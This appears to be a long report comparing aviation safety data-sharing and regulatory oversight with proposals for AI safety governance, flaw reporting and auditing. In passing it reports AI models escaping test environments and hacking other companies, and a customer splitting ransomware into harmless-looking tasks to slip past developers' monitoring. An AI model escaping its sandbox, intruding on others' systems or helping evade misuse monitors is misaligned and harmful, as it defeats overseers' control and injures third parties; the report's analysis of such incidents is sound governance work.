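In 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), whose members include the FAA and NASA. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins stresses an early decision that airlines would share safety data openly and not compete on safety. Airlines do not advertise having fewer crashes than their rivals.

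CAST runs something like the assurance loop for a whole industry. A 2003 presentation hosted by ICAO shows the steps. One team studies accidents and incidents to identify hazards and the factors behind them. Another develops "safety enhancements", which CAST compares by cost and expected reduction in risk before adding them to its plan. A measurement team then checks whether the enhancements work and looks for new or changing risks. Airlines adopt the enhancements voluntarily.

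One hazard CAST addressed was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as the TWA crew did near Dulles. CAST's plan included a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and warns the crew in time to climb. By 2005 the FAA required the system on all American airliners with turbine engines.

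### What the 83% figure measures

The risk of dying in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, which credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, published the same figure with the same qualification.

Because of this qualification, the 83% figure doesn't show how many of the avoided deaths should be credited to CAST. The terrain warning system was in CAST's plan, but the FAA also required it, and some airlines had begun installing it before either step.

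No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline in 1998, so the FAA cannot have reached 83% by comparing that year alone with 2008. The figure must depend on averages over several years or on an estimate of risk, and the choice of years matters a great deal. Two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, and a baseline that included them would make almost any later period look good. People also tend to start safety programmes after bad years, and better years usually follow bad ones anyway.

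Because adoption is voluntary, airlines may adopt an enhancement at different times. A fairer test would be to check whether precursors such as terrain warnings became rarer at each airline after adoption. That would show the enhancement's effect, but not necessarily CAST's, since some airlines might have adopted it without CAST.

CAST next aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. Accidents are so rare that one crash can decide whether CAST meets such a target. The collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. Warning data existed before the collision, but nobody had acted on them.

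### ASIAS and its auditors

CAST at first studied mainly accidents, but these became too rare for it to learn much from them. In 2007 the FAA introduced Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines government databases with airlines' flight data and voluntary reports from their employees. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' confidential data so that the FAA does not have to. By September 2020 the system included 41 airlines, which accounted for 99% of airline operations by the FAA's count.

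*Government-Industry Data and Information Sharing Programmes* reports that ASIAS has nearly 50 large airlines as members, along with dozens of business aviation operators, universities, manufacturers and repair stations. It describes three tasks that ASIAS shares with CAST: monitoring known risks, evaluating controls already in use and detecting new risks. For terrain, that could mean counting how often the warning system sounds near each airport across all members' flights. A cluster of warnings at one airport would suggest a badly designed approach route, which no single airline could change.

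The US Transportation Department's inspector general has audited the programme twice and found prediction to be a weak point both times. Guzzetti (2013) reported in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* that the programme's advanced capabilities were still limited. The Washington Times (2013) summarised the audit as finding that the FAA was "years away" from using the data to predict problems and kept postponing its target date. Congress later asked the agency to speed up, and the FAA sent the Senate a progress report (FAA, 2020). The second audit, in March 2021, reported that the FAA did not expect to integrate predictive capabilities fully until 2025 and lacked a robust way to prioritise requests for analysis.

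The auditors also criticized how little access FAA inspectors had to the data. In 2013 the FAA did not let inspectors see the confidential data. By 2021 they received some information from ASIAS, but not the national trends that could have improved their oversight of airlines. They made little use of the non-confidential data because they had no guidance on it and could find similar data elsewhere. The FAA accepted all three of the audit's recommendations.

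Some of this secrecy is needed to get the data, since airlines would probably send less if inspectors could read the raw records. But a national trend does not identify an airline, so withholding the trends protected hardly anyone. It also weakened oversight, because an inspector who knew that unstable approaches were rising across the country could have asked each airline what it was doing about them, without seeing anyone's reports.

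### Data4Safety

Europe's programme, Data4Safety, is younger and covers less of the industry. It is a voluntary partnership led by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and it began with a feasibility study in 2015. By autumn 2024, EASA (2024) listed 59 members, including 24 national authorities, 14 airlines, eight air traffic organisations, eight airports, Airbus, Boeing, and associations of pilots and controllers. The 14 airlines operate about 1,935 aircraft, equal to just under a third of the commercial fleet in EASA's member states, based on figures in *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)* (Kinders, 2025).

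Members contribute safety reports, flight data and air traffic data, which analysts combine with weather records. A contractor chosen by EASA holds the data under the supervision of a panel of members, according to *2024* (2024), EASA's preview of the programme's year. An airline can compare its results with those of the others without learning which airline each result belongs to. Representatives of all the groups sit on the steering board, which sets priorities.

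According to Kinders, members must keep the data confidential, and nobody may use the programme for commercial purposes or for "targeted oversight" of a particular organisation or person. A "rule of three" also limits what analysts display, apparently by hiding a result unless at least three airlines contributed to it. This protects an airline that would otherwise be easy to identify, but if only two members fly to the coastal airport, the programme cannot show either of them the other's unstable approaches.

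One of its first detailed studies concerned incorrect altimeter settings. An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, so crews must enter the local pressure before landing. A setting 10 hectopascals too high makes the aircraft appear about 280 feet higher than it is. In May 2022 a controller at Paris Charles de Gaulle gave the crew of an Airbus A320 a setting with that error, and the aircraft came within a few feet of the ground before it reached the runway. Crews normally check their altitude against their distance from the runway, but this check uses the same altimeter, so it does not reveal the error.

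An airline might see only one such case in years. An air traffic service handles every airline's flights, and many aircraft transmit their pressure setting to the ground, so the French service could compare these settings with the correct pressure. According to a paper published by ICAO, errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times as frequent as the value ICAO had set of two per ten million approaches, which means they occurred in between one in 5,000 and one in 500 approaches. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed the results in its own study.

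French work on the problem had already led to new controls. According to a document from IATA, the airlines' trade association, French controllers were instructed to repeat the pressure when a crew first calls the tower, and the French work contributed to a European safety bulletin of March 2023. EASA revised the bulletin after further incidents. EASA's *Incorrect Barometric Altimeter Setting* (2025) recommends that controllers give every arriving crew the pressure at least once and hear it read back correctly, and that they use the transmitted settings to catch errors. The recommendations are not mandatory.

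This is a good example of what data from many airlines can do, but the original bulletin did not come from Data4Safety, whose study began a year later, in 2024. The revised bulletin does not mention the study. The programme's work on approach paths has also not yet produced a control. Kinders (2025), in *Demo Sessions*, gives average rates of 5.7, 10.5 and 6.1 events per 1,000 approaches, apparently before, during and after the pandemic's collapse in traffic. An airline whose rate doubled in the middle period could see that others had the same problem, and look for causes such as pilots having flown too little. An EASA conference summary reports 19 actions on approach paths, but these were still proposals.

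EASA planned to move the Data4Safety programme from development to full operation in 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) added the programme to the agency's strategic priorities.

### What AI developers share

AI developers have the same blind spot as the twenty airlines, and their customers can exploit it. The customer who divided a ransomware program into a dozen tasks could have given four to each of three developers. A developer that reviewed all of the account's tasks together would still have seen only a third of the program. A trick that works on one model often works on others too.

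Higgins proposes an AI equivalent of CAST, with companies, regulators and academics as members. The proposal also includes a button in every AI product that would send reports to both the company and the shared organisation.

The largest developers already have a private channel for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much information members share or whether a warning has ever led a member to change a safeguard.

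Flaw reports from outside researchers don't seem to spread well between AI developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

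FLARE-AI is a single form meant to solve this. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters of such material are directed to the proper authorities and can't continue with the form, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Everyone else answers at least six questions. The software then produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it.

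Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. The team has not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI delivers warnings but does not check what recipients do with them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had called for a coordination centre to route reports to every affected company. A centre with its own staff could also notice that five researchers had found versions of the same flaw.

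### The SAFE draft

The most ambitious proposal came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations hosted by the Linux Foundation. On 4 August 2026 the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish guidance. The draft followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face.

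Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* adds that a company could not excuse itself by saying it had believed the target was simulated. Members would also preserve evidence such as prompts, permissions and records of what the AI system did. The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

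| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on what it has done to fix the problem |

The 90-day update improves on Part 5, which sets no deadline for reassessing a failed control. But the listed incidents involve AI systems operating outside their permitted environment. In the ransomware case, the model wrote code for a customer without leaving that environment, so its developer would probably have nothing to report. FLARE-AI would accept the case because it takes any flaw that someone with bad intent could use.

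The Linux Foundation promises that SAFE will have neutral governance, with no company or part of the industry controlling its findings. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* that this leaves SAFE without a neutral public body like NASA to receive the reports. Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, and proposes that reports be confidential and lessons public by default. Under this proposal, a company could correct errors and point out risks but would not be the only judge of what SAFE publishes.

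The objection is strong, though aviation does not always give the data to a public body. A non-profit organisation holds the airlines' data for ASIAS, and a contractor holds it for Data4Safety. Neither competes with the airlines or can punish them, and a public authority set up both arrangements. SAFE could hire a similar custodian, but it would still need someone other than the companies to decide what the custodian may publish.

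Companies would also need a reason to report. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that encourages pilots to report. Axios reports that the draft contains no legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat information, and an NVIDIA executive reported "very little pushback".

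The companies that matter most may not take part. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance (Cybersecurity Dive), and neither is Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). ASIAS would similarly be far less useful without the three largest airlines. In August 2026, SAFE was only a draft open for public comment.

### Competition, secrecy and attack methods

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information with rivals. Telling a competitor that a particular trick defeats a safeguard is unlikely to be a problem. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal risk grows when companies discuss how they will respond. If developers agreed to delay their next models until all of them had fixed the flaw, a court might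 treat that as an agreement to restrict supply, even if the motive was good. A rule like Data4Safety's against commercial use of the data would help, as would an outside custodian that gives members results without showing them each other's records.

Developers also have more reason than airlines to keep their data private. An airline reveals little about its business plans by sharing its rate of unstable approaches, but detailed tests of a safeguard can show a rival how it works. Reports of misuse contain customers' conversations. If developers shared the names of banned users, the hospital technician one developer banned by mistake could lose access to every major model at once.

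The hardest problem is that shared reports of AI flaws can help attackers, a risk with no real counterpart in ASIAS or Data4Safety. Nobody can use a table of unstable approaches to crash an aircraft, but someone could follow a precise description of how to get ransomware out of a model. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copies by default, though each recipient still has one. If every recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report before the flaw is fixed, the risk of a leak is 6% when the report goes to three developers and 33% when it goes to twenty organisations.

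It would be safer to send the exact method only to developers whose models are likely to have the flaw, and to give everyone else a general description until those developers have fixed it. A description such as "Customers are splitting ransomware into harmless-looking tasks" is enough for another company to start testing its own monitoring, and a competent criminal would learn very little from it.

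## How does a regulator check that the loop works?

An airline can describe the whole assurance loop in its manual without ever running it. The manual might require a quarterly check of every risk control, name the managers responsible and include a form for the new risk assessment. An inspector who reads only the manual would find nothing wrong, even if nobody has filled in the form for three years. According to MITRE's *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021), an audit against the minimum requirements shows whether an SMS is complete, but finding out whether it works in practice takes a separate evaluation.

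### Four levels of maturity

Many regulators evaluate an SMS on a four-level scale that the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) popularised. In SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), a feature of an SMS is "present" if the organisation has documented it, so an undocumented practice does not reach even the first level, however well it works. A feature is "suitable" if it fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks, "operating" if people use it and it produces an output, and "effective" if it achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety.

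One of the tool's indicators is whether the organisation verifies that its risk controls are working and effective. The right-hand column below applies it to the airline with the unstable approaches.

| Level | Evidence the tool asks for | What an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A process for assessing whether controls are applied and effective | A chapter in the manual on checking controls |
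| Suitable | Defined responsibilities, methods and timelines, with contractors included | The chapter names the chief pilot, requires flight data and sets a quarterly review |
| Operating | The organisation is verifying its controls | Completed reviews, including one of the old speed rule |
| Effective | The organisation assesses its controls and acts to make them effective | The airline replaced the speed rule, and unstable approaches fell from 30 to about 7 per 1,000 landings |

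Inspectors can judge the first two levels largely from documents, but for the upper two they need to see records of actual decisions and talk to staff. SM ICG also tells inspectors to look for controls that the organisation changed because of an assessment. This is a good test of the loop, because an airline whose reviews have found every control effective for five years may be excellent, but more likely its reviews are not thorough.

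SM ICG advises regulators to refuse a certificate until every process is present and suitable. Once the SMS has had time to mature, an inspector should issue a formal finding against any process that is not operating. If a process is operating but not effective, the inspector may suggest improvements but should not issue a finding.

There are two reasons for this approach, though it seems lenient toward ineffective processes, which let accidents happen. Effectiveness is partly a matter of judgment, and a company that expects a penalty for admitting that a control failed has a reason not to admit it. SM ICG similarly discourages numerical scores, warning that they can create the wrong behaviour. American law also gives inspectors some leverage, because an airline violates Part 5 if it identifies an ineffective control and does not reassess the risk.

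EASA, the European regulator, has its own Management System Assessment Tool. *Aviation Safety Oversight Tools, Technologies, and Techniques* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025), a survey for the FAA, covers it along with several others. EASA's tool uses the same four levels but follows European rules, which treat safety management and compliance monitoring as parts of a single management system. In Europe, the result can also affect how often inspectors visit. An authority normally has to complete its inspection cycle for an airline within 24 months, but may take 36 if the airline has shown, among other things, that it manages its risks effectively.

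Saving inspectors' time in this way makes sense, but a company rated too generously then gets fewer of the visits that could reveal the mistake. Regulators also know little about how well their own oversight works. Gilbert and colleagues found that independent audits of oversight mostly measure how fully a regulator has implemented it, again on maturity scales, and called for research into whether oversight reduces risk.

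### The FAA's three checks on aircraft makers

The FAA's 2025 order to the inspectors of aircraft makers combines three kinds of check.

| Check | When it happens | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Activity review | During a meeting or investigation that would take place anyway | How the company handled one particular matter |
| Compliance audit | During existing audits of production and the quality system | Whether the SMS meets Part 5 |
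| Maturity assessment | Every 12 months | The level that each of the four SMS components has reached |

The maturity assessment draws on the results of the other two and guides the next year's oversight. The FAA uses the same four names for its levels, but it requires an "effective" SMS to have shown continued improvement that is reflected in the company's safety performance. That standard is hard to apply to a small manufacturer with almost no accidents or failures, because its figures may be too sparse to show improvement.

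The order doesn't cover all companies equally. A company that designs an aircraft and licenses another to build it gets no compliance audit under the order, so its maturity rating depends on activity reviews alone. Activity reviews also cover parts makers that have no SMS, but the FAA can only give them advice. The FAA starts this oversight only after evaluating a company's finished SMS. Established aircraft makers have until May 2027 to put theirs into operation, so there is little experience of how well the oversight works.

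Of the three, the activity review comes closest to testing the loop. In one of the FAA's examples, a safety engineer meets a manufacturer to investigate a failure that the manufacturer has reported, as the rules require. The engineer asks how the company learned of the failure, and whether it revealed a new hazard, an ineffective control or a shortfall in performance, such as staff not following a procedure. For a new hazard or an ineffective control, the engineer asks what the company's risk management concluded, whether the company accepted or reduced the risk, and possibly whether it warned other organisations. For a shortfall in performance, the engineer asks what the company has corrected. The engineer records the answers and gives the company feedback.

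A company would find it difficult to pass this check with a well-written manual, because the engineer starts from a real failure and the company cannot substitute a case it handled better. But the questions in the example do not cover whether the new control later worked. To check the whole loop, an engineer would have to come back some months later and ask to see the monitoring results.

### Tracing an employee's report

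Inspectors can also start from the summaries of employee reports that aircraft makers must send the FAA every six months under section 5.71(c). The principal inspector, who leads the oversight of a manufacturer, picks one or more reports from the summary and asks the same questions about each.

The chance of finding a wrongly dropped report depends on how many reports the inspector traces. Suppose a manufacturer wrongly drops one in five of the reports that should have led to a new risk assessment. An inspector who traces one such report, chosen at random, from each of the year's two summaries has a 36% chance of finding a dropped one (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). With ten from each summary, the chance is about 99%. But the manufacturer writes the summaries, so the inspector cannot select a report the manufacturer left out. Asking a few employees what they have reported, then looking for those reports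 in the summary, would help reveal omissions.

### What inspectors can ask to see

FAA's *Aviation Organizations Performance of SMS*, a guide for the industry, lists records that inspectors may request. They include:

- performance assessments that judge whether risk controls are effective
- records of the accountable executive's reviews
- minutes of safety meetings at which managers discussed new hazards
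- completed risk assessments, with the method used to reach each rating
- signed forms showing who accepted a risk and with what authority
- evidence of action, such as new procedures, equipment or training

A regulator can learn more from the connections between these records than from any one of them separately. If an audit in April found that a control did not work, there should be a risk assessment soon afterwards that mentions the audit, and a signed decision. A company can have many audits and risk assessments with nothing to link them.

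The FAA does not receive most of these records. Under Part 5, as published by eCFR, companies must "make available" on request information demonstrating that their SMS complies. The FAA takes this to mean that companies must give inspectors access to the records but need not submit them. The six-monthly summaries are an exception.

Staff may write more frankly if the records stay with the company, and the FAA could not read every hazard log in the industry anyway. But an inspector has to know what to ask for, and the FAA cannot search five manufacturers' logs for a shared hazard unless someone has requested all five.

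### What the Boeing panel found

After the two 737 MAX accidents, Congress ordered an expert review of how manufacturers of large airliners manage safety when the FAA delegates some of its certification work to them. The panel examined Boeing, where more than 1,000 employees do this work for the FAA. Between March 2023 and February 2024, it read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, considered seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

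*Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the FAA panel's report, concluded that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected both the ICAO and the FAA frameworks, but that many employees could not explain the purpose of the SMS or their part in it. The panel thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to comply with the requirements. Boeing had concentrated on risk management and, to some extent, safety policy, and had not fully implemented the other components, including safety assurance. Boeing counted how many employees completed SMS training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

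Several of the findings concern places where the loop could fail. Employees distrusted the anonymity of the company's reporting system and preferred to tell their managers about problems. Managers did not consistently enter those concerns into the SMS, so a manager could know about a problem that never reached a risk assessment. Some managers could be asked to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain. Older safety processes continued alongside the SMS, and the panel could not tell which measurements belonged to which. Employees who did the FAA's delegated work were better protected from pressure by managers than before, but the panel still saw opportunities for retaliation through salaries and layoff rankings.

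A reviewer who had read the 4,000 pages but skipped the interviews could easily have given Boeing a good report. The panel did not use the four-level scale, but its description fits an SMS that was present but only partly operating. The comparison with the FAA's current oversight is limited because Part 5 did not yet apply to aircraft makers when the panel reported, and the FAA's order came more than a year later. Even so, the panel doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee the expanding SMS rules at Boeing, and recommended that the agency prepare its engineers and inspectors to do so. In FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, including the nine addressed wholly or partly to the FAA.

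Inspectors also missed weaknesses at airlines, which had been under Part 5 for years by then. In February 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines. Southwest had often given pilots incorrect figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft. It had also bought used aircraft from foreign airlines and flown them without confirming that earlier repairs met American standards. The FAA knew about both problems but accepted the airline's argument that the risks were low. Its inspectors did not evaluate the airline's risk assessments, and the FAA had given them no guidance on doing so. In 2021 the inspector general reported that inspectors at American Airlines had accepted explanations that missed the root cause of maintenance problems, and had closed cases before the airline finished correcting them.

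The Southwest case is more troubling than a missing record because the airline could show a risk assessment for a known problem. An inspector checking only that each step had taken place would have been satisfied. Someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether the risk rating is right.

### Who could trace a misuse finding?

An inspector tracing the ransomware case through an AI developer's records would do better to start with the security company's alert than with the risk register, because the register would not show a finding that nobody entered in it. The developer should be able to show when it received the alert, who concluded that refusal and monitoring had both failed, how the risk assessment changed, who approved the new monitoring and what happened when staff tested it.

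No American agency assigns inspectors to AI developers as the FAA does to aircraft makers. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from developers to investigate possible violations or study the industry, but it does not check every year whether developers change their controls in response to findings. A developer's own auditors could do this if they were independent of the product teams, though outsiders would have to trust what the auditors reported.

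*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts audit the developers of the most capable AI models. The auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is deliberate misuse. They would also have access to confidential material, including governance records and staff interviews, the kinds of sources that exposed the problems at Boeing.

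The proposal's four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas aviation's maturity levels describe how good the company is. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice in AI and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and depend less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Tracing a misuse finding would probably require level 2, since the auditors would have to choose the case and see the original records.

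The proposal is also more demanding than the FAA's yearly cycle in one respect. AI systems change constantly, so an audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, and a serious incident or a new release would prompt another review. The main weakness is that the developer would usually choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and creating a body to supervise the auditors. None of these measures would give an auditor the FAA's power to enforce a correction.

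### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has already done some outside checking of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers of the company's models. METR reviewed the part about AI that speeds up AI research, not misuse by customers. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data.

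In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access to the private version of the report mattered because, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

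Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers when a redaction mattered.

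Two weeks earlier, METR staff had worked under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

| | METR, October | METR, November | FAA inspector |
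|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other data | Any records needed to show that the SMS complies |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic could redact confidential information | The law bars release of data that identify a company |
| Power to require a correction | None | None | Yes, for breaches of Part 5 |

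The public sees more of METR's work than of an FAA inspector's, but METR can examine only what Anthropic agrees to show it. These reviews also test whether a risk assessment is sound at one moment, and do not track a finding from the day it arrives until someone confirms that a new control works.

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in the same August report shows why such tracing would be useful. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the classifiers meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 11 months on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict, so this finding did reach the risk assessment. In SM ICG's terms, the control was present but not operating on that traffic, and a reviewer who read only a description of the safeguards would have had no reason to suspect it. An auditor could have found the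 gap by sending a few test requests through every route into the model, including the one contractors used.

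## Why have warnings in service failed to change controls?

After a crash, investigators read the records of every organisation involved and trace each warning to the people who received it, so their reports are the best evidence of how the assurance loop fails. In the accidents below, it failed in five ways: somebody held data but never analysed them; somebody analysed a warning but wrongly judged the risk tolerable; a manufacturer or regulator gave advice that nobody had to follow; an organisation chose a control that came too late; or the people who understood the danger had no power to remove it.

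### Advice without force: the DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables. The pilots still landed at Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents but cannot order changes, found that a baggage handler could force the door's handle shut when the latches had not fully engaged. That July it recommended a lock to prevent this, and vents to stop the floor from collapsing if a door still came off. The FAA could have made the changes compulsory with an airworthiness directive. Instead, its head agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would issue service bulletins, which airlines could follow in their own time.

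One bulletin added a small window through which ground staff could check the locking pins. Another added a metal plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. That December, McDonnell Douglas delivered a DC-10 to Turkish Airlines without the plate. The aircraft's records showed that it was in place. On 3 March 1974, nobody checked the pins through the window before that aircraft left Paris. The door blew off, the floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people on board died.

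The early steps of risk management went well. Within a month of Windsor, investigators had identified the hazard and proposed controls that would have dealt with it. The process failed afterwards, when the FAA left the fix to voluntary action and nobody checked that it had been installed on the aircraft.

The DC-10 also shows that a warning can achieve little when the person giving it lacks authority. Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote a memo predicting that more doors would come open in the next twenty years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the memo to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared that Convair would have to pay for the changes. After the Paris crash the FAA required a redesigned lock, and in 1975 it also required wide-body aircraft floors that could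 survive the loss of a door.

### Waiting for the permanent fix: Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

Even a compulsory control takes time to design and install, and an aircraft may crash in the meantime. From May 2008 Air France crews reported briefly losing airspeed readings at high altitude because ice had blocked the probes that measure speed. On 27 April 2009 the airline decided to fit a newer model of probe to its Airbus A330s, and the first ones arrived on 26 May. On 1 June flight 447, which still had the old probes, lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

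Installing the new probes a month earlier might not have saved the flight, since the newer model could ice over too. The European regulator later required airlines to use mostly probes from a different manufacturer. The bigger safety gap during the wait for new probes was in pilot training. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. Air France could have provided this training without waiting for any parts.

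For the Boeing 737 MAX, the authorities did introduce an interim control, but it failed. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and new flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew regained control by switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser in the tail, but did not mention this in the maintenance log. The mechanics therefore knew about only some of the symptoms, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

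On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this emergency to their flight manuals. An FAA analysis dated 3 December then projected about 15 further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the FAA analysis public in December 2019.

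The projected fifteen crashes were spread over several decades, so the risk in any few months was much smaller than the total might suggest. If the fleet eventually reached 5,000 aircraft and each flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would be one for every 10,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service, the chance of another crash in the four months after Lion Air was about 1%. An official who trusted the analysis could have thought it reasonable to wait for the software.

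The official would have been wrong to trust the estimate. It was probably far too low, although an event with a probability of 1% does sometimes happen. The estimate depended on how well crews would cope, and the NTSB later found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had not allowed for the many alarms that the faulty sensor set off at once. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the FAA's instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

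The FAA had followed the steps of the loop by identifying the hazard, estimating the risk, choosing an interim control and beginning work on a permanent one. But in accepting the risk, it relied on an interim control that nobody had shown to work with ordinary crews under realistic conditions.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020. The new software compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Pilots must also train for the emergency in a simulator. Congress told the FAA to require aircraft makers to have an SMS, which led to the 2024 extension of Part 5.

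### Data that nobody analysed: Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac hit a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, one of several helicopter routes the FAA had published for the area.

According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The count came from the industry's pooled data programme, ASIAS, but was made only after the collision.

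The FAA ran the control tower, published the helicopter routes and held the radar data. It therefore had the information and the power to act on it, though in different parts of the agency. Two of its computer systems could measure how close aircraft came to one another, but nobody routinely added up the results, and the agency had no standard definition of a close approach. Price (2026) told the board, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, that the first estimates of the number of close approaches conflicted with later ones.

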